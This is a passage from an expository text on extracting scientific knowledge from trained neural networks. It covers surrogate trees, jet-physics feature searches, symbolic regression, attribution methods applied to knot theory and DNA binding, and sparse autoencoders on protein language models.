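The first test in the heart-disease tree surprisingly lists high fasting blood sugar and typical angina, the kind of chest pain that doctors associate with heart disease, among the signs that a patient is healthy. This is more likely to reflect how patients entered the data than a new medical relationship. People without chest pain may have been tested only because something else had alarmed their doctors, which would make those with typical angina look healthier by comparison. The search may also have added the blood-sugar condition for a very small gain. High fidelity would not help to choose between these explanations.

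Lift control offered the best chance of learning something, because the network outperformed the best control methods people had designed. TREPAN reduced the network to a tree of four tests that agreed with it about 90% of the time, and most disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. In the tree, a lift on its way up does not stop at any floor from the second to the ninth. This rule suits the training simulation, where every passenger was travelling down, but we can learn little from it about lifts in general.

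### Searching a larger set of variables

A tree of any size can use only the variables it is given. Votes, codons and blood sugar are meaningful on their own, but a tree for photographs of the retina would have to test the brightness of individual pixels. A network may respond to how blood vessels branch, which no readable list of pixel tests could express. Researchers therefore need more meaningful variables than pixel brightness before they can rewrite such a network.

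One option is to search a large library of meaningful quantities for those that reproduce the network's decisions. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson did this in particle physics in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020). Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A jet from a W boson, a heavy particle that decays into two quarks, usually contains two clusters of energy, while a jet from a single quark or gluon usually contains one.

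Physicists already had six standard measurements for telling these jets apart. On simulated data, a small network that combined all six had an AUROC of 0.9504, while a network given each jet as a 32-by-32-pixel image had an AUROC of 0.9531. The image network's advantage is tiny, but it is nine times its margin of uncertainty.

To compare two ways of scoring jets, Faucett and colleagues introduced a measure called average decision ordering (ADO). They take pairs that consist of one W jet, x, and one ordinary jet, y. If f and g are the two scores,

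ADO = share of pairs for which f(x) − f(y) and g(x) − g(y) have the same sign

An ADO of 1 means the two scores always rank the same jet higher, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. Values below 0.5 are treated as if the score were reversed. ADO resembles the AUROC but compares a score with the network instead of the true labels. Suppose a network ranks three of four pairs correctly and a candidate measurement ranks all four correctly. The candidate has the better AUROC, but its ADO with the network is only 0.75 because the two disagree on one pair.

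The search then has three steps:

1. Find the pairs that the known measurements, combined, order differently from the image network.
2. Calculate every candidate's ADO with the image network on those pairs alone, and select the highest.
3. Add the selected candidate to the known measurements, retrain the combination, and repeat if a gap remains.

Using only the disputed pairs keeps the search from selecting a quantity that repeats what the six measurements already contain.

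The library held 7,545 candidates, built by multiplying the energy at several points in the jet by the angles between them. One round was enough. The winning candidate was

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

Here z is a pixel's share of the jet's momentum across the beam, θ is the angle between two pixels, and the sum runs over every choice of four pixels, with repeats allowed. The result is zero unless energy landed in at least three different pixels. Squaring z gives extra weight to the most energetic particles. By itself the quantity had an AUROC of 0.803, but adding it to the six known measurements raised their combined AUROC to 0.9528, which matches the image network's within the uncertainty.

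Many of the other high-ranking candidates also squared the energies. Physicists had not used quantities of this form for the task, perhaps partly because they prefer quantities that stay the same when a particle splits into two travelling in the same direction or gives off another with almost no energy. Theorists can calculate such "safe" quantities much more reliably. The top-ranked candidate is not safe. The best safe candidate ranked 5,531st and left the combined AUROC at 0.9507, so a library restricted to safe quantities would have missed the overlooked class.

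It is less clear that the image network uses the winning quantity. Adding it left the ADO between the combined measurements and the network unchanged at 0.971. The new combination was as accurate as the network but still ordered about 3% of pairs differently, which Faucett and colleagues took as a sign that the network had information they had not captured. They had found a useful quantity, at least for simulated jets, but only weak evidence about how the network works.

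Members of the same group soon applied the method to recognising electrons. In *Learning to Identify Electrons*, Collado, Howard and colleagues (2020) found two simple measurements that physicists did not normally use for this task and that nearly closed the performance gap with an image network.

### Fitting formulas to the inside of a network

A library search can only find quantities that someone has included. *Symbolic regression* builds its own by combining variables with operations such as addition, division and powers until a formula fits the data. It works well with a few variables, but the number of possible formulas soon becomes unmanageable as more are added. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) got around this by training a network with separate parts and fitting a formula to each. If two parts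 have a billion possible formulas each, searching them together covers a billion billion combinations, while searching them separately covers two billion formulas.

They first tested the idea on simulated particles that move under known forces. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages for each particle, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. Forces on an object add up in the same way, so the messages might come to represent forces.

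The messages matched the true forces only when the researchers had designed the network and its training to make them readable, and even then not in every case. When messages could contain 100 numbers and nothing kept them short, the forces explained less than 4% of the variance in the messages. When each message had only as many numbers as the space had dimensions, forces explained at least 94%. A penalty that pushed unneeded numbers towards zero worked almost perfectly for springs and gravity-like forces, but for electric charges the forces explained less than 1% of the variance.

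For particles in three dimensions whose attraction falls with the square of the distance, symbolic regression gave this formula for one number in the message:

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) m₂ / r³

Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes, r is the total distance and m₂ is the mass of the other particle. The numerator grows in proportion to distance, so dividing it by r³ gives the correct inverse-square law. To avoid needlessly complicated formulas, Cranmer and colleagues chose the one with the steepest drop in error relative to the complexity added.

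They then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. The data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. A formula designed by hand, which adds up the masses of all neighbours within a fixed distance, had an average error of 0.121. The formula extracted from the network had an error of 0.088. In it, the contribution of each neighbour is

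(C₄ + M) / (C₅ + (C₆ r)^C₇)

where M is the neighbour's mass, r is its distance and each C is a fitted constant. A neighbour's influence fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at a boundary. The network also led to a formula that uses speeds instead of masses and has an error of 0.120. This could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly, and Cranmer and colleagues describe both formulas as new.

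The comparison with the older formula slightly favours the new one, which has seven adjustable constants against three. A physicist who allowed influence to fade with distance might have done as well by hand. In a more convincing test, Cranmer and colleagues left out the densest fifth of the halos, trained the network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form. The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those used in training, but much more accurate on the ones left out. The network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142 on the missing halos, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

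Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) later applied the approach to real orbits in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*. They trained a similar network on thirty years of solar system motion and recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of the planets and moons. They had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network and knew what the answer should be. Symbolic regression has meanwhile become an established tool. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) covers it in its own section, separate from readable models and from methods for explaining trained networks.

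### Training a readable model directly

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, objects to explaining networks with surrogates at all. If a surrogate had perfect fidelity, nobody would need the network. Any other surrogate misrepresents the network on some inputs, and its users may not know which ones. Rudin also argues that readability need not reduce accuracy, because a carefully built readable model often predicts as well as a network when the variables are meaningful.

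TREPAN's results seem to be counterevidence, because trees learned from a network were usually more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. In his thesis, Craven tested TREPAN on six classification problems. Its trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on five of them, and the advantage over both was statistically significant on three of those five.

But Craven chose the six problems because networks did better on them than tree-learning programs, so the results don't show how often this happens. The competing programs also date from the early 1990s and build a tree one test at a time, without going back to improve earlier choices, so another readable model might have matched the network. Craven's thesis also presents BBP, an algorithm that learns small, readable networks directly, which is Rudin's approach.

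The jet study offers a fairer comparison because Faucett and colleagues searched the same library of quantities in three ways, each time starting from two basic measurements. Choosing quantities step by step according to their agreement with the image network gave much better results than choosing them step by step using the true labels. Some jets are impossible to classify correctly, and a search that uses the true labels keeps returning to them, whereas one that follows the network can move on. A brute-force search that tried candidates directly, without the network's guidance, did about as well but needed far more computing, so the network reduced the work of finding a readable model but wasn't essential to it.

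Rudin is concerned with decisions about people, where a misleading explanation can do direct harm. A scientist looking for a hypothesis can tolerate an imperfect surrogate if someone tests the hypothesis afterwards. But if a readable model predicts as well as the network, the network has no extra accuracy for a surrogate to explain.

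## Measuring which inputs the network relies on

A surrogate has to imitate the whole network, but researchers often need to know only which inputs the network relies on. They can then look for the relationship themselves. An *attribution* method gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. Researchers can score the features inside a network in the same way.

### Why the gradient can miss important inputs

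The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same. Back-propagation calculates gradients for the weights during training, and it can also calculate them for all the inputs in a single pass. A *saliency map* is a picture of the gradients for every pixel of an image.

Gradients are misleading when the output is saturated, meaning that it has stopped responding to its inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a small network that adds two inputs but whose output cannot exceed 1:

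F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When both inputs are 1, a slight change in either has no effect, so both gradients are 0. Removing one input has no effect either, because the other keeps the output at 1. Both tests suggest that neither input matters, yet removing both would change the output to 0. The same thing can happen when an X-ray shows two clear signs of a disease and either alone would be enough for the network to diagnose it.

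### Comparing an input with a baseline

One solution is to explain why the output differs from the output for a *baseline*, a neutral input such as a black image. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, changes the baseline x′ into the actual input x in a straight line. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

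IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

For the small network above, take a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 2). Along the line between them, the two inputs are α and 2α, so their sum reaches 1 when α = 1/3. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each averages 1/3. The first input's score is 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 and the second's is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The scores add up to 1, which equals the rise in output from the baseline. This equality between the total score and the change in output holds for any network and is called completeness.

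Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. For each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its total input. It then works back through the network, multiplying these ratios. In the example, a hidden unit computes 1 − x₁ − x₂ and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network subtracts that output from 1. Between the baseline and the input (1, 2), the unit's total input falls by 3 and its output falls by 1. The ratio is 1/3, so the inputs again score 1/3 and 2/3.

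The methods do not always give the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. They argue that integrated gradients is the natural choice because it is the only method of its type that meets certain conditions, such as giving equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of conditions.

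Such proofs do not make the scores easy to interpret. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 if the second input were 0. Another method, Shapley–Shubik, gives each input 1/2. It switches the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

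The baseline also affects what researchers can find. Under integrated gradients, an input that equals its baseline value always scores 0. If the baseline is a black image, a black patch that indicates disease would not show up. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence as the baseline.

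### Pooling scores into a general pattern

Each set of scores explains the output for a single example. If every input has a fixed meaning, such as a patient's age, researchers can average each input's scores over the data set. They usually drop the minus signs first, because otherwise an input that raises some predictions and lowers others could appear to have no effect.

This does not work for DNA, where the same short pattern can appear anywhere in a sequence. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that finds recurring patterns in three steps:

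1. Add up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence, and keep the stretches whose totals stand out from the noise, which the user can estimate from shuffled DNA. These stretches are *seqlets*.
2. Line up similar seqlets and group them into clusters.
3. Average the scores within each cluster, position by position.

The averaged scores show how much each letter contributes at each position, which can differ from how often the letter occurs there. For example, some stretches of DNA have copied themselves around the genome, so a cluster may contain hundreds of nearly identical copies. The whole stretch then looks important if judged by letter frequencies, but the averaged scores highlight only the few letters that affect the prediction.

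### The signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians distinguish knots by their *invariants*, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with volumes and lengths that can be measured. Other invariants are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

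In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, suspecting that the geometry might predict the signature. The team included researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and mathematicians such as the knot theorists András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. They used existing mathematical software to calculate the invariants of about 2.7 million knots, and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. The network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the knots in the test set, compared with 25% for guessing, and was never wrong by more than 2.

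To see which invariants mattered, the team used the plain gradient, averaged over the data set:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L / ∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's error and xᵢ is one of the invariants. Three inputs had the highest scores. The team then trained a new network on those three alone, and it did as well as the original. This is stronger evidence than the scores, because it does not depend on whether the gradient is a good measure of importance.

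The three inputs describe the surface of a tube around the knot. The surface is a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side runs along the knot and has length λ. The other goes around the tube and may slant, so describing it takes two numbers, the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ.

The scores did not show how the three numbers combine. After studying plots of the data, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

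slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6, and the signature is −8. In general, the slope is close to twice the signature. A linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy.

The team first conjectured that the difference between the two could not grow faster than the knot's volume:

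|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here σ is the signature, and c₁ and c₂ are the same for all knots. Several large data sets supported the conjecture, but the team then generated about 36,000 knots to try to disprove it, and found counterexamples.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain how the conjecture fails. Adding q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q. The difference between the two grows with every twist, but the volume stays below a fixed limit. Such heavily twisted knots are rare in a random sample, so the error had not shown up in millions of ordinary examples.

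The mathematicians corrected the conjecture and proved that a constant c exists for which every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The new term, the injectivity radius inj(K), is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop, as it does after many twists. After the original three inputs, it was among the highest-scoring, so attribution also helped with the correction. The largest value of c that any knot in the data required was 0.234, and the mathematicians suggest 0.3 may be enough for all knots.

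### Whether the discovery needed deep learning

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the press and the paper had exaggerated the network's role. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds that machine learning contributed to only two. It showed that the geometry predicts the signature, and it narrowed the inputs to three. People or conventional software did the rest, including choosing the invariants, defining the slope and proving the theorem.

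Davis also argues that a neural network was a strange choice. Deep learning is most useful when many inputs have a complicated relationship to the answer, as with the pixels of an image. Here there were about a dozen inputs, and a simple formula related the three that mattered to the signature. Davis concludes that "a conventional statistical analysis would probably have sufficed". He also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition", because being told which three numbers predict a fourth does not give anyone an intuitive understanding of why they do.

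The team describes the facts in much the same way. They call their method a "test bed for intuition" that shows mathematicians whether a suspected relationship exists and where to look for it. They accept that older methods can find simple relationships but say they become impractical when the relationship is nonlinear or the objects are complex. In the paper with the proof, the mathematicians say that machine learning revealed an unexpected nonlinear relationship between the signature and Re(μ), which led them to define the slope.

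Davis is probably right that a simpler method could have found the three inputs. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that simple models often match deep networks on structured mathematical data, and advises researchers to "always try the simple thing first". *Singularity Formation* (2026) reports that a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which is designed to be readable, showed the same dependence on μ and λ without a separate attribution step. But nobody had found the relationship with simpler methods, even though many mathematicians had studied these invariants. One reason may be that KnotInfo, an online table of knots, listed Re(μ) without its plus or minus sign, which would have hidden much of the pattern from anyone who compared the columns.

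Davis considers deep learning much more important in the team's other result, which concerns the *combinatorial invariance conjecture*. Certain pairs of permutations have both a graph and a short polynomial, and the conjecture is that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have more than 360,000 nodes, far too many to study by eye. The team trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph, then used gradients to find the nodes that most influenced its predictions. One type of connection between those nodes was unexpectedly common. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph into two parts, and they proved a formula for calculating the polynomial from those parts. Davis agrees that the network supplied information the mathematicians had not anticipated.

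### How Nanog binds to DNA

Proteins called transcription factors help turn genes on and off by attaching to DNA at short sequences known as motifs. Biologists knew many of the motifs but not how the distance between them affects binding. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied this with a network called BPNet.

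The researchers first measured where four transcription factors attach to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They found 147,974 regions of 1,000 DNA letters with clear binding, and trained BPNet to predict the pattern of binding from the letters. On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet located the peaks about as accurately as a repeat experiment. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeats. We can therefore trust what it learned about the position of binding more than what it learned about the amount.

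Avsec and colleagues scored every letter with DeepLIFT and used TF-MoDISco to pool the scores into 51 patterns. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of those came from DNA that had copied itself around the genome. The researchers chose 11 of the other 33 to represent the main motifs.

In the scores around the motif for Nanog, a protein that helps keep stem cells from specialising, important letters unexpectedly recurred about every 10.5 positions, roughly one full turn of the DNA helix. This pattern was not visible in letter frequencies, because the letters were not especially common there but strongly affected the prediction when present.

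The researchers then used BPNet to simulate experiments. They inserted a Nanog motif into random DNA, recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, and measured how it changed when they added a second motif at different distances. A second Nanog motif increased predicted Nanog binding, and the size of the increase rose and fell at regular intervals as the distance grew. A nearby motif for another protein, Sox2, also increased predicted Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding.

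These results describe the network, so Avsec and colleagues looked for the same spacing in the genome. Nanog motifs tended to be separated by multiples of about 10.5 letters, and the original measurements showed stronger binding at those distances. BPNet had selected the motifs for this analysis, but in 2022 *MEPP* reported evidence from outside the network. A statistical method applied to another type of binding data found Sox2 motifs at intervals of about 10 letters around Nanog motifs.

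Finally, the researchers edited the DNA of living cells. They chose one region with both motifs and changed two letters in either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif. For each edit, they grew three separate cell lines and measured binding again. The results matched BPNet's predictions:

| Edited motif | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit and weaker at the nearby Nanog motif |
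| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif and weaker in the surrounding area |

The edits confirmed that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but not the reverse, at least in this region. They did not directly test the preference for 10.5 letters, because none of them changed the distance between motifs. Testing it would require inserting or deleting letters to move one motif to the opposite side of the helix.

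The reason for the spacing is also uncertain. Motifs one turn apart are on the same side of the DNA, where proteins attached to them could touch. But the DNA in a cell is wrapped around spools of protein, and Nanog may bind more readily to the side that faces outwards.

### Recent work in biology

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other proteins and cell types. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used it to find weak motifs, which differ from the ideal sequence and are hard to distinguish from chance matches. They trained one network to predict which DNA is accessible, meaning open enough for proteins to reach, and another to predict binding. A conventional search for similar sequences returned many motifs that the accessibility network did not use, and even the 5,000 best matches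 among those showed almost no binding.

Weilert and colleagues also changed two letters in one weak motif in living cells. The surrounding DNA became significantly less accessible, as the network had predicted, although the size of the effect differed slightly from the prediction. The accessibility network did not learn the Nanog motif, which fits other evidence that Nanog does not open DNA by itself.

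Attribution is harder to check when nobody knows which inputs should matter. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, examined large networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. When the networks identified a cell's type, genes that biologists already use as markers of that type scored well above chance. The researchers also simulated a system of 128 genes so they would know exactly which genes controlled which. Their conclusions about what the network had learned depended heavily on the baseline and the random model they used for comparison.

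High scores for known marker genes are reassuring, but they do not show that an unfamiliar gene with a high score is a discovery. That gene's score might reflect a real influence, a confounder or a poor choice of baseline. Some saliency maps also need a more basic check that they depend on what the network has learned.

### Reading networks when language models can prove theorems

In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to predict the rank of elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x + 1. The rank describes how plentiful an equation's solutions in fractions are. The networks' inputs were numbers, one for each prime up to 10,000, based on how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime. Accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 99.8%, depending on the complexity of the curves.

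Early in training, the gradients rose and fell across the primes in a pattern like *murmurations*, waves that mathematicians first noticed in such data with the help of machine learning. Later, larger primes had less influence, as they do in an older formula for estimating the rank. During the first three passes through the data, a simple weighted sum based on the gradients gave the same rank as the network for all 1,000 curves tested. The match worsened as training continued, so the finished network's gradients should not be treated as the weights of a formula.

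Large language models can produce new mathematical results more directly, as statements with proofs, so nobody has to extract the results from a network's weights. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogues results that OpenAI released in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation.

Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PatternMiner* that language models are good at settling precise conjectures, while small networks can help to find patterns in large sets of examples when nobody yet knows what to conjecture. In their system, a language model generates the examples, trains small models on them and interprets the results. It then forms a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and tries to write a proof.

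Zeng and colleagues tried the system on five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics and obtained new results on four. The small models' contribution is hard to judge. Several patterns found by reading them were already known theorems, and one of the new results came from a construction that a person had told the system to look for. Another new result concerned the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which Davies and colleagues had studied in 2021. It limited how the conjecture could fail, but OpenAI resolved the whole conjecture soon after Zeng and colleagues submitted their paper.

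## Splitting internal activity into nameable features

Attribution can score the units inside a network as well as its inputs, but a high score for a unit helps little if nobody knows what the unit represents. Hinton could name units in his family-tree network because one encoded nationality and another encoded generation. In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore try to rewrite the network's representations as features that each have one meaning. Since 2023, a popular tool for this has been the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to describe each representation using a few features from a large set.

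### Why a unit can have several meanings

A network usually has to encode many more patterns than it has units. The smallest version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, has 320 units per layer, while protein databases list thousands of families, binding sites and other properties. Any one protein has only a few of these, and properties that rarely occur together rarely interfere. The network can therefore give each property its own combination of units and let the combinations overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

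In an invented example, a network has only two units, A and B, to encode three properties of a protein:

| Property | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Binds zinc | 1 | 0 |
| Sits in the cell membrane | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Carries an export signal | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When a protein has two of the properties, their values add up. A zinc-binding membrane protein puts A at 0.5 and B at 0.87.

Someone who studied unit A alone would see a value of −0.5 for membrane proteins and for exported ones, and could not give the unit a sensible name. But if we plot A against B, the three properties are arrows 120 degrees apart, so each direction has a clear meaning even though neither unit does. The arrangement breaks down when properties occur together too often, because a protein with all three gives 0 on both units, the same as a protein with none.

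### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a representation x into a longer list of numbers z, one for each feature, and the decoder uses z to rebuild x as closely as it can:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The W's are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt representation. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in z is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

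‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose an SAE for the two-unit network has found the three directions in the table, and its biases are zero. For a protein that only binds zinc, x is (1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns exactly (1, 0).

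Without the penalty, this would be one of many answers that rebuild (1, 0) perfectly. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 1 and 1 also work, but they would wrongly describe the protein as having all three properties. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for those strengths and 0.1 for the single active feature, so training favours the single feature.

The penalty also makes active features slightly too weak. If the zinc feature has a strength of 0.95, the reconstruction error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095. The total of 0.0975 is lower than the 0.1 for the correct strength. *Top-K* SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest values:

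z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (x − b) + c))

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common design in recent work. The user has to choose K. For the zinc-binding membrane protein, the encoder's values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE misses one of the protein's two properties if K is 1, while if K is 2 it detects both, but at half their true strength because the two arrows partly cancel.

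### From a numbered feature to a description

Researchers first choose which layer's activity to split. Biohub, a research organisation, focused on a layer three quarters of the way through its protein model ESMC. According to its *ESMC SAE Overview*, representations at that depth are often the most useful across tasks.

Researchers also choose the number of features. In a small set, one feature might respond to every site that binds a metal. A larger set may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and loops that bind calcium. No single number is correct, so the number of features in a published sparse autoencoder reflects the researchers' choice as well as what the network has learned. A second training run on the same data may also give different features.

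Training the SAE requires no labels, only the network's representations of many inputs. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used 5 million protein sequences. Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, add some that activate it weakly or not at all, and look for what the strong ones have in common. With thousands of features this takes too long by hand, so a language model usually drafts the description.

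Researchers then test the description on inputs that the language model has not seen. The model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to each input, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real values. Simon and Zou did this for 1,200 features with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72.

That is a good score, but a description could earn it and still be wrong in an important way. Claude predicted only the highest response anywhere in a protein, so a description that named the right protein family could do well even if the feature marked two particular amino acids that the description did not mention. Claude also received the database entry for each new protein, which makes familiar patterns easier to predict than unfamiliar ones. One lower-scoring feature responds to a spiral structure that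 occurs in proteins with very different functions and has no label in the database.

### Protein features and missing labels

ESM-2 learned by predicting amino acids that its developers had hidden from it in protein sequences. Nobody told it what any protein does. For each of the six layers of the smallest version, Simon and Zou trained an SAE that expands the 320 units into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts maintain, using the F1 score:

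F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the amino acids a feature marks that carry the label. Recall is usually the share of labelled amino acids that the feature marks, but Simon and Zou used the share of labelled stretches in which the feature marks at least one amino acid. One feature, for example, marks just two positions in a type of DNA-cutting region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its ordinary recall would be 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. The adjusted recall and the resulting F1 are both 1. The adjustment is fair to narrow features, but it also gives a broad label to features that may detect something much more specific.

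Simon and Zou counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. That is about 25% of the features and 14% of the units, so much of the gap comes from having 32 times as many features. But the features also matched more distinct concepts, 143 compared with 15 for the units.

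All of those concepts were already known, because the comparison only works with known concepts. The apparent mistakes, where a feature responded strongly to a protein without the expected label, are more interesting. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern in the remaining protein, so the feature was right and Swiss-Prot was incomplete. A second feature led to a missing label for a region found in protein-cutting enzymes, which InterPro also confirmed. In both cases, the SAE found an example of a known pattern that was missing from Swiss-Prot but already in InterPro.

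A third feature responds to bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. It marks amino acids next to where one of those enzymes is known to bind a sugar compound and a magnesium ion. Simon and Zou suggest that the same positions are binding sites in related enzymes where those sites are not labelled. If they are right, this would be new information about those enzymes, but someone still has to test it.

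Simon and Zou also checked that some features affect ESM-2's predictions. Three features respond to glycine when it appears at every third position, as it does in collagen. They increased these features at one glycine and hid the amino acid three places along. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Features that respond to any glycine changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers increased them.

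Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than a fifth of the features overall. The rest are a place to look for undiscovered biology, since the databases have gaps. *MotifAE* reports that the main catalogue of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and other complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025. However, a feature can also lack a label because it describes something biologists already understand but haven't recorded in the databases.

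Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested this using the shape of the protein's backbone. They trained new SAEs on the same small model and measured properties such as how sharply the chain bends and twists around each amino acid. In the fourth layer, 61% of features had a statistically significant association with a database label for particular amino acids, while 93% had one with local shape and composition. A missing database label is therefore poor evidence of novelty. However, significant associations can be weak, so shape does not necessarily explain 93% of the features. The study also found features that shared a database label but responded to different shapes within the labelled region, a distinction the label did not capture.

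The number of familiar features also depends on the network. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) compared the 8-million-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of ESM-2, using SAEs of the same size. Features from the large model matched 233 of 476 concepts, while those from the small one matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE.

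Researchers need data on a particular outcome to tell which features matter for it, because matching features to a database does not show this. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) selected features that help predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. They treated any such feature with no known function as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism.

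*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies the same approach to nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features associated with high melting temperatures corresponded to known sources of stability, such as chemical bridges between two parts of the chain. Others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. Biologists can already identify the amino acid at each position, so the possible discovery is the link to stability. The researchers had to interpret the features by hand, and the amino acids remain candidates until someone changes them and measures the effect.

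### ESMC and its 16,384 descriptions

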